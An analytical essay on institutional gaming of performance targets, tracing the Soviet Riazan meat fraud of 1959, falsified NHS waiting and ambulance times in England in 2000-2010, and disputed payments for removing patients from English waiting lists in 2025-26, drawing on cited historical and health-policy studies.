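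In *Выступление заместителя председателя Бюро ЦК КПСС по РСФСР А.Б. Аристова*, a speech to Riazan's party committee, Aristov (1961) explained that such checks got no further because, whenever one seemed likely, Larionov and his colleagues telephoned Moscow or travelled there to have it stopped. Averkii Aristov was in a position to know, as he ran the party's bureau for the Russian republic as Khrushchev's deputy and had saved Larionov's job in 1952, when Stalin wanted to dismiss him.

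On 11 May 1959 the heads of four central committee departments sent the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, a memo reporting illegal practices in several regions and singling out Riazan for "especially gross" violations. One of the four, Vladimir Semichastny, later recalled in an interview cited by Sushkov that Nikolai Ignatov, the party secretary for agriculture, was furious that the four were discrediting a region the leadership wanted to build up. Khrushchev took the memo more calmly and even, Semichastny thought, with understanding. Aristov asked another of the four to draft proposals, but nothing came of them.

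Semichastny helped to depose Khrushchev in 1964, so his impression of Khrushchev's mood deserves some caution. The party later moved him and another signatory to posts far from Moscow. Sushkov implies that this was a punishment but doesn't prove it.

In October the deputy head of the republic's statistical service became suspicious of the sudden 26,000 tons and sent two officials to Riazan on the 15th. Zenin telephoned to protest, Larionov demanded that the officials leave, and their superiors recalled them.

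The central committee sent most letters of complaint to Riazan's own party committee, which dismissed them as slander. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked in a district procurement office, wrote to Khrushchev and to the party control commission. He described how shops, farms and accountants had exchanged papers for three or four days until the plan was complete, and he asked where the meat was. The district's first secretary assembled 43 people to hear speakers denounce Evtiukhin as a drunkard, and collected more than 60 signatures against him. Evtiukhin backed down. Larionov also had the KGB trace people who had written anonymous letters.

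### Collapse and blame

Larionov promised 200,000 tons of meat for 1960. The region no longer had enough animals to meet that target, and he was drinking heavily. By September Moscow had decided to remove him, and on 22 September he shot himself. The Presidium announced that he had died after a serious illness, but officials around the country soon heard the truth. Sushkov thinks the leaders might otherwise have let the affair fade, since Riazan had already disappeared from the national newspapers.

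The campaign had ruined the farms. On 1 October 1960 Riazan's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and owed 350.2 million, according to figures Harrison quotes from the historian Oleg Khlevniuk. Many farms could not pay their workers, who stopped turning up.

Five leading officials in Riazan lost their party membership, but nobody there faced criminal charges. Investigations elsewhere led to the largest purge of regional first secretaries in the post-Stalin period. In January 1961 Khrushchev told the central committee he was puzzled that nobody had checked Riazan's claims, since there must have been warnings. He removed Aristov, who became ambassador to Poland. According to Sushkov, the other members of the Presidium noticed how readily Khrushchev had shifted the blame. When they deposed him in October 1964, Leonid Brezhnev blamed him for the Riazan affair.

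### Why Kirov cheated less

Gorlizki tests whether pressure from above is enough to explain the fraud by comparing Riazan with Kirov, a region under similar pressure. Kirov was a farming region north-east of Moscow that competed with Riazan for the national lead in meat. Its first secretary, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was if anything harsher than Larionov.

| Meat reported for 1959, in tons | Riazan | Kirov |
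|---|---|---|
| Total | 150,000 | about 97,000 |
| Bought | 39,500 | about 37,000 |
| Underweight cattle left on farms | 31,200 | 3,100 |
| Receipts for meat that never moved | 16,800 | under 1,000 |

Kirov bought almost as much meat as Riazan but made far less use of the riskier methods. Gorlizki attributes the difference to personal ties. A false receipt worked only if farms, shops, procurement offices and accountants kept quiet, and a district secretary would organise this only if he expected his superior to protect him. Larionov protected his allies. He refused to let the regional KGB chief look into letters from Sasovo, the district with the most false receipts, and had a statistical inspector dismissed after he found irregularities there. Larionov's long-standing allies ran the five districts with the most false receipts, which together accounted for over a third of the total.

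Pcheliakov sacked people constantly. In 1954 and 1955 alone, 40 of the first secretaries of Kirov's 42 districts lost their posts. When allegations of fraud surfaced in 1960, he purged the leadership of one district and urged the prosecutor to bring charges, so anyone who cheated for him could expect to take the blame. In Riazan, by contrast, 15 of the 18 district secretaries closest to Larionov in 1956 were still in post in 1960. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Gorlizki chose those 18 for having had Larionov's steady support.

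Officials in Riazan offered a simpler explanation, fear. They told investigators that Larionov had spoken of fixing hooks to his office ceiling, from which the regional leaders would hang if the campaign failed. These witnesses had an obvious reason to stress coercion. Fear also doesn't explain why Kirov cheated less than Riazan, since Pcheliakov carried out his threats more often than Larionov did. Ideology, the other common explanation, doesn't explain the difference either, because both regions shared the same enthusiasm for overtaking America. Fear and ideology do help to explain why both regions made impossible promises, and so does imitation. Pcheliakov later said it had been hard to restrain himself when other regions were promising up to three plans.

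Riazan also had a much larger gap to hide than Kirov. Without purchases and fraud, each region would have reported somewhere near 60,000 tons, but Larionov had to account for 150,000. Kirov's pledge for 1960 was just as unrealistic, at first 130,000 tons and then 180,000, yet its false receipts for the first half of that year came to only 895 tons. This supports Gorlizki, though not conclusively, because the pressure in Riazan had peaked in the last three months of 1959, and by the end of 1960 the scandal had already broken.

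Gorlizki's best evidence that loyalty went beyond self-interest is a secret meeting in a wood outside Riazan on 15 September 1960. Seven district secretaries discussed going to Moscow to plead for Larionov, who by then could do nothing for them, but decided against it. In Sushkov's version, Larionov tried to organise the delegation, but it failed because several secretaries refused to go. This makes their loyalty look weaker, although even attending the meeting was a risk. The pledge created the demand for fraud, and the ties in Riazan probably explain how it grew so large.

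### Whether lying did less harm

Harrison argues that the fraud was better for consumers than honest success would have been. To deliver 150,000 tons of real meat instead of relying on false receipts, Larionov would have had to slaughter far more of the region's herds, leaving less meat for years afterwards.

This is convincing for the meat that existed only on paper, but less so for the purchases, which took food from other places and cost the equivalent of two thirds of the farms' later debt. The false success also encouraged Larionov to promise even more for 1960 and led other regions to make pledges of their own. In both cases, farms had to find real animals for at least part of the new pledges.

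Harrison's comparison also leaves out the option of missing the target and admitting it. Tula had accepted the Order of Lenin in the same month as Riazan and pledged to double its meat deliveries. In January 1960 its first secretary admitted that the region had met only 73 per cent of its pledge. He then proposed a higher pledge for the coming year, so admitting failure was possible but did little to make the targets more realistic.

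### What Khrushchev wanted

Khrushchev could say that he had asked for honesty. On 16 October 1959, he told women from Riazan at a Kremlin reception that if they found they would fall somewhat short, they should admit it and the central committee would not condemn them. Aristov quoted the remark in that form in January 1961. By May the leadership was citing a more generous version, at least in English translation. In the CIA's *CC/CPSU Letter and Accompanying Resolution Concerning the Eradication of Fraud* (1961), a translated party circular, the central committee blamed Riazan's leaders for ignoring Khrushchev's "timely warning" to speak up if they could not fulfil the three plans.

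This public offer is hard to reconcile with an instruction to cheat. But five months earlier the Presidium had received the memo about Riazan, and Khrushchev had not ordered an investigation. Zenin later said that Khrushchev had personally approved counting 31,200 tons of underweight cattle. Aristov maintained that the region had permission to count only 10,000 tons. Both men had a reason to distort the truth, Zenin to spread the blame and Aristov to protect Khrushchev. In December 1959 Khrushchev assured the central committee that Larionov would never make an unrealistic pledge.

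He also demanded the meat without providing the means to produce it. Kometchikov describes farms across central Russia that lacked the machinery and buildings to increase production quickly. Tula requested 17.7 million rubles for livestock buildings and other projects, and in August 1959 the agriculture ministry offered it 5 million.

Khrushchev wanted a figure that could be met only by fraud, and he had grounds to suspect how Riazan was reaching it. The evidence doesn't show that he wanted false receipts as such, or knew how many there were. Checking would have been easy, because inspectors had already exposed one false receipt by asking a farm chairman a question. If Semichastny's account of the memo is right, Khrushchev avoided finding out from May 1959 onwards, and so counts as having wanted the gaming. Aristov and Ignatov belong in the same category. The inspectors and statisticians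 opposed the gaming until their superiors stopped them.

After the scandal, the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting. In a circular, the central committee told party bodies to stop the "shameful practice" of forwarding complaints to the people they were about, but it also called for more competition between farms and regions, "on an even broader basis". Khrushchev condemned promises that nobody could keep, but he blamed the people who had made them.

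## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals, 2000 to 2010

The British government pays for the National Health Service (NHS) out of taxes, and most treatment costs patients nothing, so the service has long rationed care by making people wait. In the early 1990s some waited more than two years for an operation. Public concern about waits helped bring Tony Blair's government to office in 1997. From 2000 it tried to shorten them in England through a system of targets that Bevan and Hood call a watered-down version of the Soviet one. Hospitals gamed the new targets in many ways, but much of the reported improvement was real, unlike Riazan's meat figures.

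### Stars and lost jobs

The government cut the longest permitted wait for planned hospital treatment in stages. *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, gives the limits as 18 months in 2000, 15 in 2002, 12 in 2003, 9 in 2004, 6 in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. Ministers had announced the cuts up to 2005 in advance, so hospitals had little reason to hold back for fear that doing well would bring a tougher target.

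In 2001 the Department of Health began publishing a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each hospital trust, an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals. It soon rated ambulance services and other parts of the NHS too, about 600 organisations in all. Each rating used about 50 measures, but a few key targets counted most, and for hospitals these were mainly about waiting times. Trusts with three stars gained more freedom from central control.

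A trust with no stars faced public humiliation, and its chief executive could lose their job. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, recount that the health secretary called the twelve zero-rated hospitals of 2001 the "dirty dozen", and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Nurses at one zero-rated hospital asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform.

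A unit reporting to the prime minister tracked a handful of targets, and the Treasury attached others to departmental budgets. The Department of Health set targets for the trusts, whose boards and managers put pressure on staff. Nearly twenty other bodies inspected or assessed some part of the service. Even so, nobody systematically audited the performance figures, many of which came from the trusts whose ratings depended on them.

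### Rearranged care and false records

The target for emergency departments was to treat patients and then admit, discharge or transfer them within four hours. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients stayed longer than that, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the target, which may have delayed help for other people who needed those ambulances.

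In all these cases, hospitals rearranged care and could still record the times correctly. A related target required hospitals to give anyone who needed admission a bed within 12 hours. Some hospitals met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds, which comes closer to false reporting because little changed except the label.

Patients' accounts suggest that the official times were also too favourable. In 2004/05 the official figure for stays of under four hours was 96 per cent, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey reported a stay that short. The 19-point gap is a poor measure of how much staff falsified, because patients may misjudge the time, those who first waited in an ambulance might well include that wait, and some hospitals relied on recording systems more than ten years old.

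The evidence of falsification is clearer in the ambulance service. The target was to reach 75 per cent of category A calls (those that might be immediately life-threatening) within eight minutes. The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the NHS at the time, examined how many calls each service had reached at each response time. Normally the number falls gradually as response times get longer. In about a third of services, staff had "corrected" times by hand, and the number dropped suddenly after eight minutes.

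For each suspicious case, the inspectors used the calls that took between seven and eight minutes to predict how many should have taken between eight and nine. In most of these cases, the actual number fell outside the range that chance would normally produce. One service had spikes at every minute because its staff had rounded the times, which was poor record-keeping rather than gaming. The Commission estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved a service's result by at most 6 per cent.

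Loose definitions may have mattered more. Each service decided which calls belonged in category A, and the share of calls placed there ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if an ambulance could arrive in time, or changed the category afterwards. The inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Services were also alleged to have moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. The move rearranged care in a way that was arguably efficient, but it left rural patients waiting longer.

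Auditors also found false records in the waiting lists for surgery and outpatient appointments. The National Audit Office's *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists* (2001) examined nine trusts, which together had wrongly altered nearly 6,000 patients' records. Junior staff made some of the changes by following an established but incorrect procedure, while others looked like deliberate manipulation. Four trusts had identified the problem themselves, but at the other five it emerged only after outside pressure. Accountancy Age's *NHS waiting lists 'manipulated'* (2001) reported that the auditors called the adjustments "a major breach of public trust".

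Star ratings can't explain all of the falsification, because some of it began before they were introduced. A minister's written answer in Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, dates the adjustments at St Bartholomew's and The London from 1996 and those at Salford Royal from September 1998. Governments were already pressing hospitals to shorten their lists, but without strong sanctions against managers. The later penalties probably made falsification more tempting.

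The Audit Commission, which audited NHS spending in England, spot-checked 41 trusts between June and November 2002. It found errors in at least one measure at 19 of them, and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Most of the errors may therefore have been innocent, although deliberate misreporting is harder to prove than a mistake.

The most serious harm that Bevan and Hood report came from a hospital that met the waiting-time target for new eye patients without needing to falsify its figures. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target. A parliamentary committee reported in 2003 that 25 patients had lost their vision over two years as a result, which is probably an underestimate.

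Family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours. In many places the local NHS body responded by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead, so patients who wanted one for the following week had to ring again later. This also rearranged care, but there are no good figures for how common it was.

### Whether patients waited less

The published waits fell quickly. The National Audit Office's *Inpatient and outpatient waiting in the NHS* (July 2001) reported that about 42,000 people in England had been waiting over a year for admission that March. Two years later trusts reported almost nobody waiting that long, while the share waiting over a year was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. But some trusts had already falsified figures of this kind.

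Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, tested the improvement by comparing England with Scotland. The two countries had run their health services along similar lines until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own. Scotland kept a waiting-time guarantee but did not publish each hospital's results or dismiss managers for missing it. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in Scotland from the change in England:

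effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

For example, if the share of patients waiting over six months fell by 4 percentage points in England and rose by 2 in Scotland, the estimated effect would be a fall of 6 points. The method assumes that the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. Their trends did not differ significantly before 1999, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

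The published lists were hard to compare because Scotland left out many patients who had postponed treatment or whom doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002 these patients were 28 per cent of everyone waiting. Scotland appeared to have met its 12-month guarantee but would have missed it under English rules. Propper and colleagues therefore made one estimate without these patients and another that included those whose waits were known. They made a third from hospital discharge records, which managers had less reason to alter because neither government used them to check waiting times.

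All three estimates showed that waits had fallen in England relative to Scotland. The table gives the more cautious results, from the discharge records and from the lists without the extra Scottish patients.

| Patients waiting longer than | Fall relative to Scotland, in percentage points | Fall as a share of the June 1997 level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 6 | about 20% |
| 9 months | about 4 | about 35% |
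| 12 months | 2 to 3 | about 60% |

The targets' effect on waiting times was smaller but remained after Propper and colleagues allowed for differences in spending, staffing or population health. Part of it came from Scottish waits getting longer in 2001 and 2002. The improvement in England was less clear in discharge records than in the published waiting lists, perhaps because of how the lists treated postponed and suspended patients. A hospital could suspend someone who was temporarily unavailable, and the suspended time did not count towards their wait. The published figures may therefore have exaggerated a real improvement.

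England introduced the targets, the sanctions and the published results together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Propper and colleagues valued the time saved beyond six months at about £58 million a year, roughly 0.1 per cent of the NHS budget. They left out any benefit to people who waited less than six months, so the true value was probably higher.

A second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), looked for signs that hospitals had shortened waits by neglecting other work, and found no apparent reduction in other aspects of care. According to a seminar summary (OHE, 2016), quality as measured by death rates did not suffer. That makes the most serious kinds of neglect less likely, but death rates would not have revealed what happened to the eye patients.

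The ambulance figures support the same conclusion. Only three services in England met the target of reaching 75 per cent of category A calls within eight minutes in 2000–01, compared with 26 of 31 in 2004–05. Bevan and Hamblin note that some services' results improved by up to 20 per cent, more than the manual corrections could explain. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had the same target but did not publish rankings, and in 2005–06 each reached fewer than 60 per cent of these calls in time. When Wales missed the target, its government lowered it to 65 per cent and then to 60.

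It is less certain that the faster ambulances saved lives. The Healthcare Commission, the inspectorate's successor, said meeting the target could save up to 1,800 heart attack patients under 75 each year. But the ratings did not measure how many patients ambulance crews revived. English services also made virtually no progress in reaching less urgent calls within eight minutes, which no target required.

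In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) found that the four-hour target in emergency departments shortened the stays of the patients it affected by 21 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14 per cent. They estimated how long patients would have stayed without the large spike in departures at four hours, and compared that with what happened. They used this method because there were no systematic data on waits from before the policy, and it applied to every English hospital, which left no group without the target for comparison.

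An earlier draft, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), gives more detail. Patients who left before four hours because of the target, instead of just after, left 59 minutes sooner on average. The 14 per cent fall was in deaths within 30 days, and after a year it had shrunk to 3 per cent. The method assumes that doctors did not choose which patients to hurry based on how sick they were. The hurried patients resembled the others in their recorded characteristics, but they could have differed in unrecorded ones.

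Doctors also admitted more patients to the wards to meet the target. Gruber and colleagues describe these extra admissions as placeholders, because the patients received little further treatment. The extra admissions raised government payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5 per cent. Faster treatment seems to explain the fall in deaths better than the admissions do. The fall in deaths and the time saved both varied with how ill patients were. The fall in deaths did not vary with how crowded the wards were, although crowding strongly affected the number of extra admissions.

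Bevan and Hood counted a peak in waiting times at four hours as one sign of gaming. Gruber and colleagues show that such a peak can include both needless admissions and faster care that saves lives. Falsified times could exaggerate the fall in waiting times, but they would not by themselves have saved anyone. A cluster of results just inside a limit is therefore a reason to investigate, but only weak evidence of gaming on its own.

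### What ministers and the health department wanted

Ministers wanted shorter waits and largely got them. From the end of 2001 they knew that some trusts had falsified their waiting lists. According to Hansard, the government responded by commissioning spot checks from the Audit Commission. The health department's regional offices also reviewed 13 trusts that the National Audit Office had singled out for suspending many patients while others waited over a year. The government seems to have opposed false records, at least at first.

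The department did much less about ambulances. A parliamentary committee heard about the loose definitions in 2002, and the inspectors published their evidence of altered times in 2003. In 2005 the department reviewed the service and changed the moment at which the clock started, but it did not clarify which calls counted as life-threatening or recommend any scrutiny to prevent gaming. Whistle-blowers at one trust contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, and in 2006 an audit found that six of the 31 services had failed to record response times accurately.

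Wiltshire's ambulance service was one of the worst offenders in the 2003 inspection. Between April 2005 and July 2006 its control-room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls, even though the service had changed its leadership at least twice since the inspection. The services already held the response times, and the inspectors had shown how to find suspicious ones, so repeating the check each year would have taken little work. The failure to repeat it is the best evidence that the department preferred not to know.

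In a study published in 2006, Hood interviewed senior officials and found no coherent plan in central government for dealing with gaming. Bevan and Hamblin draw on his study and call the failure to tackle gaming from the start a general weakness of Blair's targets. They also ask whether the government cared mainly about reported improvement, whether or not it was real. In 2005 Bevan and Hood wrote that checks on data were becoming weaker as responsibility for them passed from the Audit Commission to the Healthcare Commission, which had no staff based in hospitals.

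A more sympathetic explanation is that ministers might reasonably have accepted some gaming in return for treating people sooner. Bevan and Hamblin argue that a measurement system is unlikely to have much effect if it gives nobody a reason to game it. That trade-off would justify keeping the targets, but not leaving the figures unaudited, because audits could have exposed false records without making the targets less demanding.

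Ministers and the department opposed false waiting lists when auditors exposed them, but tolerated the later gaming of ambulance times, so in that case they count as having wanted it, though only weakly. Officials deserve more of the blame than ministers for the missing checks, because they ran the system and knew its details. Blair seems to have missed the effect of the 48-hour target on appointments. When a voter asked him about it during the 2005 election campaign, he apparently did not know what to say.

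### Hospital boards and staff

Boards had more to gain from gaming than the department did, because a chief executive could lose their job over a missed target. Boards also controlled the rotas, operating lists and clinics that hospitals rearranged to meet the targets, so many must have known about these changes and wanted them. Their attitudes to false records varied, as some trusts reported themselves and others changed only under outside pressure. The National Audit Office told the department to make sure that trusts did not use confidentiality clauses when staff left, and that NHS employers gave each other full employment histories. Without such rules, someone who had falsified a waiting list could more easily move to another hospital.

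Stafford Hospital is the most notorious case of a board that put targets first. Many patients there suffered appalling neglect between 2005 and 2009. A public inquiry led by Robert Francis concluded in 2013 that the trust had put national waiting targets, its finances and its bid for greater independence ahead of acceptable care. The star ratings did little to help find such neglect. An earlier study of adult critical care, cited by Bevan and Hood, had found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of treatment.

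The Francis inquiry described many missed warnings, including patients' complaints, poor survey results and high death rates. In 2007 Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, reported that senior nurses were telling staff to falsify waiting times, but the trust's managers did not resolve the matter. Outside bodies often assumed that someone else was responsible for acting. By the tests used here, the board wanted the targets met and avoided learning how meeting them harmed patients. The inquiry criticised the health department for being too remote from hospitals, which suggests that its officials missed the neglect.

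Staff were at the bottom of the hierarchy, but some of them also oversaw others. The senior nurses Donnelly worked with enforced the target on their juniors, while she tried to stop the falsification. Ambulance staff told inspectors that they felt under pressure to record the "right" answer. Staff who altered times had to hide it from auditors, but when hospitals rearranged care to meet targets, this was mostly visible. Patients could see the ambulances queueing outside, and doctors described the cancelled operations in their union's surveys.

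## Payments for taking patients off English waiting lists, 2025 and 2026

English hospitals still have an 18-week limit from the Blair years. At least 92 per cent of the cases on the waiting list for planned, consultant-led care should have waited no more than 18 weeks since referral. Hospitals have missed this standard since 2016, and by March 2024 the share was 57.2 per cent. Keir Starmer's Labour government, which took office that July, promised to restore the standard by 2029, with an interim target of 65 per cent for March 2026. It also paid hospitals to find people on the list who no longer needed care and close their cases. Because this was official policy, hospitals had no need to hide it, unlike the ambulance staff who had altered times.

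A case opens with a referral, usually from a GP, and closes when treatment starts. It also closes if the patient declines treatment or dies, if a doctor decides against treatment, or if the patient or doctor chooses to monitor the condition instead. According to NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data* (2026), 7.3 million cases were open at the end of June 2026. They belonged to about 6.2 million people, because some patients had more than one open case.

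The standard covers only open cases, so closing a long-waiting case raises the percentage that have waited less than 18 weeks. Suppose 62 out of 100 open cases have waited less than 18 weeks. If the hospital closes five of the other 38, the share rises to 62 out of 95, or 65.3 per cent, whether those five patients had their operations or had moved abroad. Until 2015 hospitals also had to meet standards for cases they had just completed. Under those standards, treating someone who had already waited too long made the figures worse.

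### A fee for each extra closure

NHS staff call the checking of a waiting list *validation*. Watson and Fisher (2025) distinguish three kinds in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, an analysis published by the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank. Technical validation removes duplicates and errors. Administrative validation gathers information to decide whether someone still needs treatment, and clinical validation identifies patients whose symptoms have gone or who need a different service. Some people stay on the list after paying for private treatment or leaving the country, so there are good reasons to check it.

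Hospitals earned £33 for each case they closed above an agreed baseline, according to *Surgery*, a written answer to Parliament by the health minister Karin Smyth (Smyth 2026). A letter to the statistics regulator from the Conservative health spokesman Stuart Andrew collects the government's other answers on the subject (Andrew 2026). NHS England, which runs the health service, paid integrated care boards £32.535 million for validation between April 2025 and March 2026. These boards plan and buy local health services.

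If all the money went on the £33 fee, it paid for about 986,000 extra closures. Yet the health department told Parliament that it did not centrally hold the number of cases hospitals had removed through validation. This is possible because a hospital can count its closures above the baseline without recording why it closed each case. But someone had to count the extra closures to pay for them, so the government should at least be able to publish that number.

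The closest figure to an official estimate comes from a "validation sprint" between April and June 2025, when hospitals removed about 250,000 more cases than in the same weeks of 2024. The government had not estimated whether the sprint was value for money. National guidance required hospitals to get a clinician's agreement before sending a patient back to the GP, and to write to both the patient and the GP. Ministers cited these safeguards but gave no figures on how often hospitals followed them.

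### Cases that leave the list without a record

Much of the dispute concerns *unreported removals*, which NHS England calculates as

unreported removals = opening list + new cases − completed cases − closing list

Take an invented month in which the list opens at 7.40 million, 1.70 million new cases join it and hospitals report completing 1.50 million. The list should then stand at 7.60 million. If hospitals report only 7.35 million, the calculation in millions is

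7.40 + 1.70 − 1.50 − 7.35 = 0.25

Hospitals opened 200,000 more cases than they reported completing, yet the list shrank by 50,000, so 250,000 cases left the list without being reported as completed.

This residual is not the number of cases that hospitals removed through validation, though the two are easily confused. In June 2026 a health minister told the House of Commons that more than 85 per cent of removals resulted from patient care and roughly 15 per cent from validation, according to Andrew's record of the exchange. NHS England rejects the claim about validation in its explanatory note *Derived unreported removals*.

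Late paperwork is one reason. Hospitals must submit each month's figures by the 13th working day of the next month, and may count only cases that closed in the month being reported. If staff discover in June that a patient had an operation in March, the case disappears from the list but does not count as completed in June's figures. A case can also disappear because the patient missed a first appointment, the hospital doesn't offer the procedure, or someone entered the referral twice. More worryingly, Watson and Fisher note that some referrals awaiting an appointment slot drop off an electronic list after 180 days if nobody acts on them, and it is unclear whether these patients ever appear in the national figures.

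When validation staff close a case before the monthly deadline, it can count as completed. The residual therefore leaves out some cases removed through validation, and it also includes many unrelated to validation.

The minister's claim about patient care was also overstated, because a case can count as "completed" without the patient being treated. In NHS England's more detailed records for 2025, only 50 per cent of the completed cases closed because treatment started, and 29 per cent closed because of a decision not to treat.

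### How much of the fall was treatment

Watson and Fisher found that hospitals completed only 86 cases for every 100 new referrals in May 2025. Yet the list fell by just under 30,000 between April and May. Unreported removals had averaged about 245,000 a month over the previous two financial years. They concluded that the care hospitals reported could not by itself explain the fall. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, had credited it to the government's interventions and the work of NHS staff. In January 2025, HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, had reported concerns that the planned payments could be "wide open to gaming".

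NHS England replied that hospitals were treating 2,300 more patients a day than a year earlier and that validation had only a small effect on the list. It added in an explanatory note that unreported removals have occurred since the statistics began, and made up 17 per cent of all removals before the pandemic and 14 per cent since 2021. NHS England also matched its records to hospital visits and found that 73 per cent of unreported removals in 2025 involved some outpatient or inpatient activity, compared with 87 per cent of completed cases. Both are minimum figures, partly because the analysis left out scans.

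The comparison with earlier years weakens part of the critics' case. Before the pandemic, unreported removals averaged 281,000 a month, more than in the period Watson and Fisher studied, yet the list was growing. The existence of unreported removals therefore can't explain why the list began to fall; something must have changed. Watson and Fisher found that unreported removals had increased since September 2023 and that the gap between referrals and completed cases had narrowed slightly.

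The figure of 73 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because an outpatient appointment counts as activity even if the doctor only examined the patient and recommended surgery. NHS England had a recorded reason for only 113,000 of the unreported removals in 2025, probably about 4 per cent of them. The patient had started treatment in 49 per cent of those 113,000 cases. Hospitals that record reasons may be more careful about whom they remove, so removals without a recorded reason could be justified less often.

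More recent figures also partly support the critics. In the year to June 2026, hospitals completed 2.8 per cent more cases per working day than in the year before, but new cases rose by 3.3 per cent. Completed cases that involved hospital admission, which include most surgery, fell by 2.4 per cent. All the growth was in cases closed without admission, which include both outpatient treatment and decisions not to treat. The list still ended the year 95,545 cases shorter. Some of that fall almost certainly did not come from treatment, but nobody can calculate how much from the published data.

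### The March 2026 deadline

The government met its interim target in March 2026, when the share of cases within 18 weeks rose to 65.3 per cent, from 62.6 per cent in February. NHS England's *“Huge moment” as the health service hits 18-week target* (2026) announced the biggest improvement in waiting times since the launch of the iPad. Unreported removals also rose in March, from 261,553 to 351,835, according to a Press Association analysis in The Independent's *Government hits key NHS target to cut waiting times for patients* (2026). They made up 17.1 per cent of all removals, which was about the pre-pandemic average but the highest share since February 2024, when a rule change raised the figure by taking about 36,000 community-service cases out of the statistics.

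HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* reported that experts attributed most of March's improvement to these removals. That is plausible for the length of the list, which fell by about 110,000 while unreported removals rose by 90,000. The effect on the percentage of patients waiting within 18 weeks was probably smaller. If all 90,000 extra cases had waited more than 18 weeks and would otherwise have stayed on the list, the March figure would have been about 64.5 per cent without the extra removals. They would then explain 0.8 points of the 2.7-point rise, enough to decide whether the government met its target. If the removed cases had waited no longer than the rest, removing them made no difference to the percentage.

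Money for treatment also helped. The head of the King's Fund, another think tank, said the government had given hospitals an extra £120 million in "sprint funding" since January. The Health Foundation's *Progress* (2026) notes that such sprints often consist of extra evening and weekend clinics, which hospitals may struggle to keep up.

The list grew again after the deadline, from 7.11 million cases in March to 7.37 million in August (Turner, 2026, *Frankie Swords warns as Nhs Waiting List England Data hits 7.37 million*). The share of patients waiting no more than 18 weeks fell only slightly, from 65.8 per cent in June to 65.4 per cent in July (Healthcare Management, *NHS waiting list rises for third time in four months*).

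We would expect this pattern if hospitals had removed patients who then came back, since a new referral normally starts a new clock, making the patient look like a recent arrival. We would also expect it if referrals were simply rising, and the list often grows at that time of year. In November 2025 the Conservative MP Caroline Johnson asked how the figures would show someone who had waited a year, gone through repeated validation and still needed treatment. According to Andrew, she did not get a clear answer.

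*NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target* (Kirby, 2026) reports a Health Foundation projection that, if recent trends continue, 92 per cent of patients will be treated within 35 weeks by 2029, almost twice the promised limit.

### The complaint to the statistics regulator

On 15 June 2026 Andrew asked the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official figures independently of ministers, whether the public could tell treated patients from those whom hospitals had removed without treatment. He attached a list of 26 attempts that MPs from three parties had made since September 2025 to get such information. By his count, the government had properly answered four. Andrew had a political interest in the matter, and unreported removals had gone equally unexplained when his own party was in office.

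The Office for Statistics Regulation largely agreed with him about the gaps. Its director general, Ed Humpherson, replied that the statistics "only partially meet" the need for this kind of detail. They do not clearly separate treatment from removal without treatment, or identify patients who later rejoin a list. He did not withdraw the regulator's general approval of the figures. Three months earlier, its *Review of compliance with the Code of Practice for Statistics* (2026) had concluded that they met official standards, but told NHS England to publish more by April about unreported removals.

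NHS England responded by publishing the explanatory note and regular totals. Nuffield Trust's *Consistent improvement needed after mixed progress during NHS ‘sprint’* (2026) welcomed the breakdown of reasons as a step towards transparency, but noted that it covered only some of the patients. In *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics*, NHS England promised a nine-week effort to improve the data in summer and autumn 2026, including a "deep dive" into why unreported removals happen.

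### An accurate list or a shorter one

Closing the case of someone who has already had the operation is not gaming, because an accurate list helps get care sooner to people who need it, which is the target's purpose. Removing someone who still needs treatment is gaming, but nobody has published how often this happens. A spokesman for the Doctors' Association UK told Pulse Today that GPs knew of patients who had lost their places, without giving a number.

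The government paid for validation openly, so it can't have missed or opposed the practice itself. It is unclear whether it wanted an accurate list or just a shorter one. The design of the fee suggests a shorter one, because a hospital earned £33 for closing a case but nothing for confirming that a patient still needed care or for restoring someone it had removed by mistake. A fee for every record checked would have been more neutral. But most errors on a waiting list are probably people who should no longer be on it, and paying for every check would reward hospitals for looking at records that were obviously correct.

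Better data could help to settle the matter.

| Evidence | If hospitals were correcting the list | If they were only shortening it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who rejoin a list for the same condition within six months | Few, with no increase during paid sprints | More after sprints and deadlines |
| How long patients had waited when removed | No sudden change at 18 weeks | A jump just past 18 weeks |
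| Interviews with a random sample of removed patients | Nearly all knew and agreed | Many still needed care or had not known |
| Outcomes of validation checks | Some restored cases and corrected dates | Almost entirely closures |

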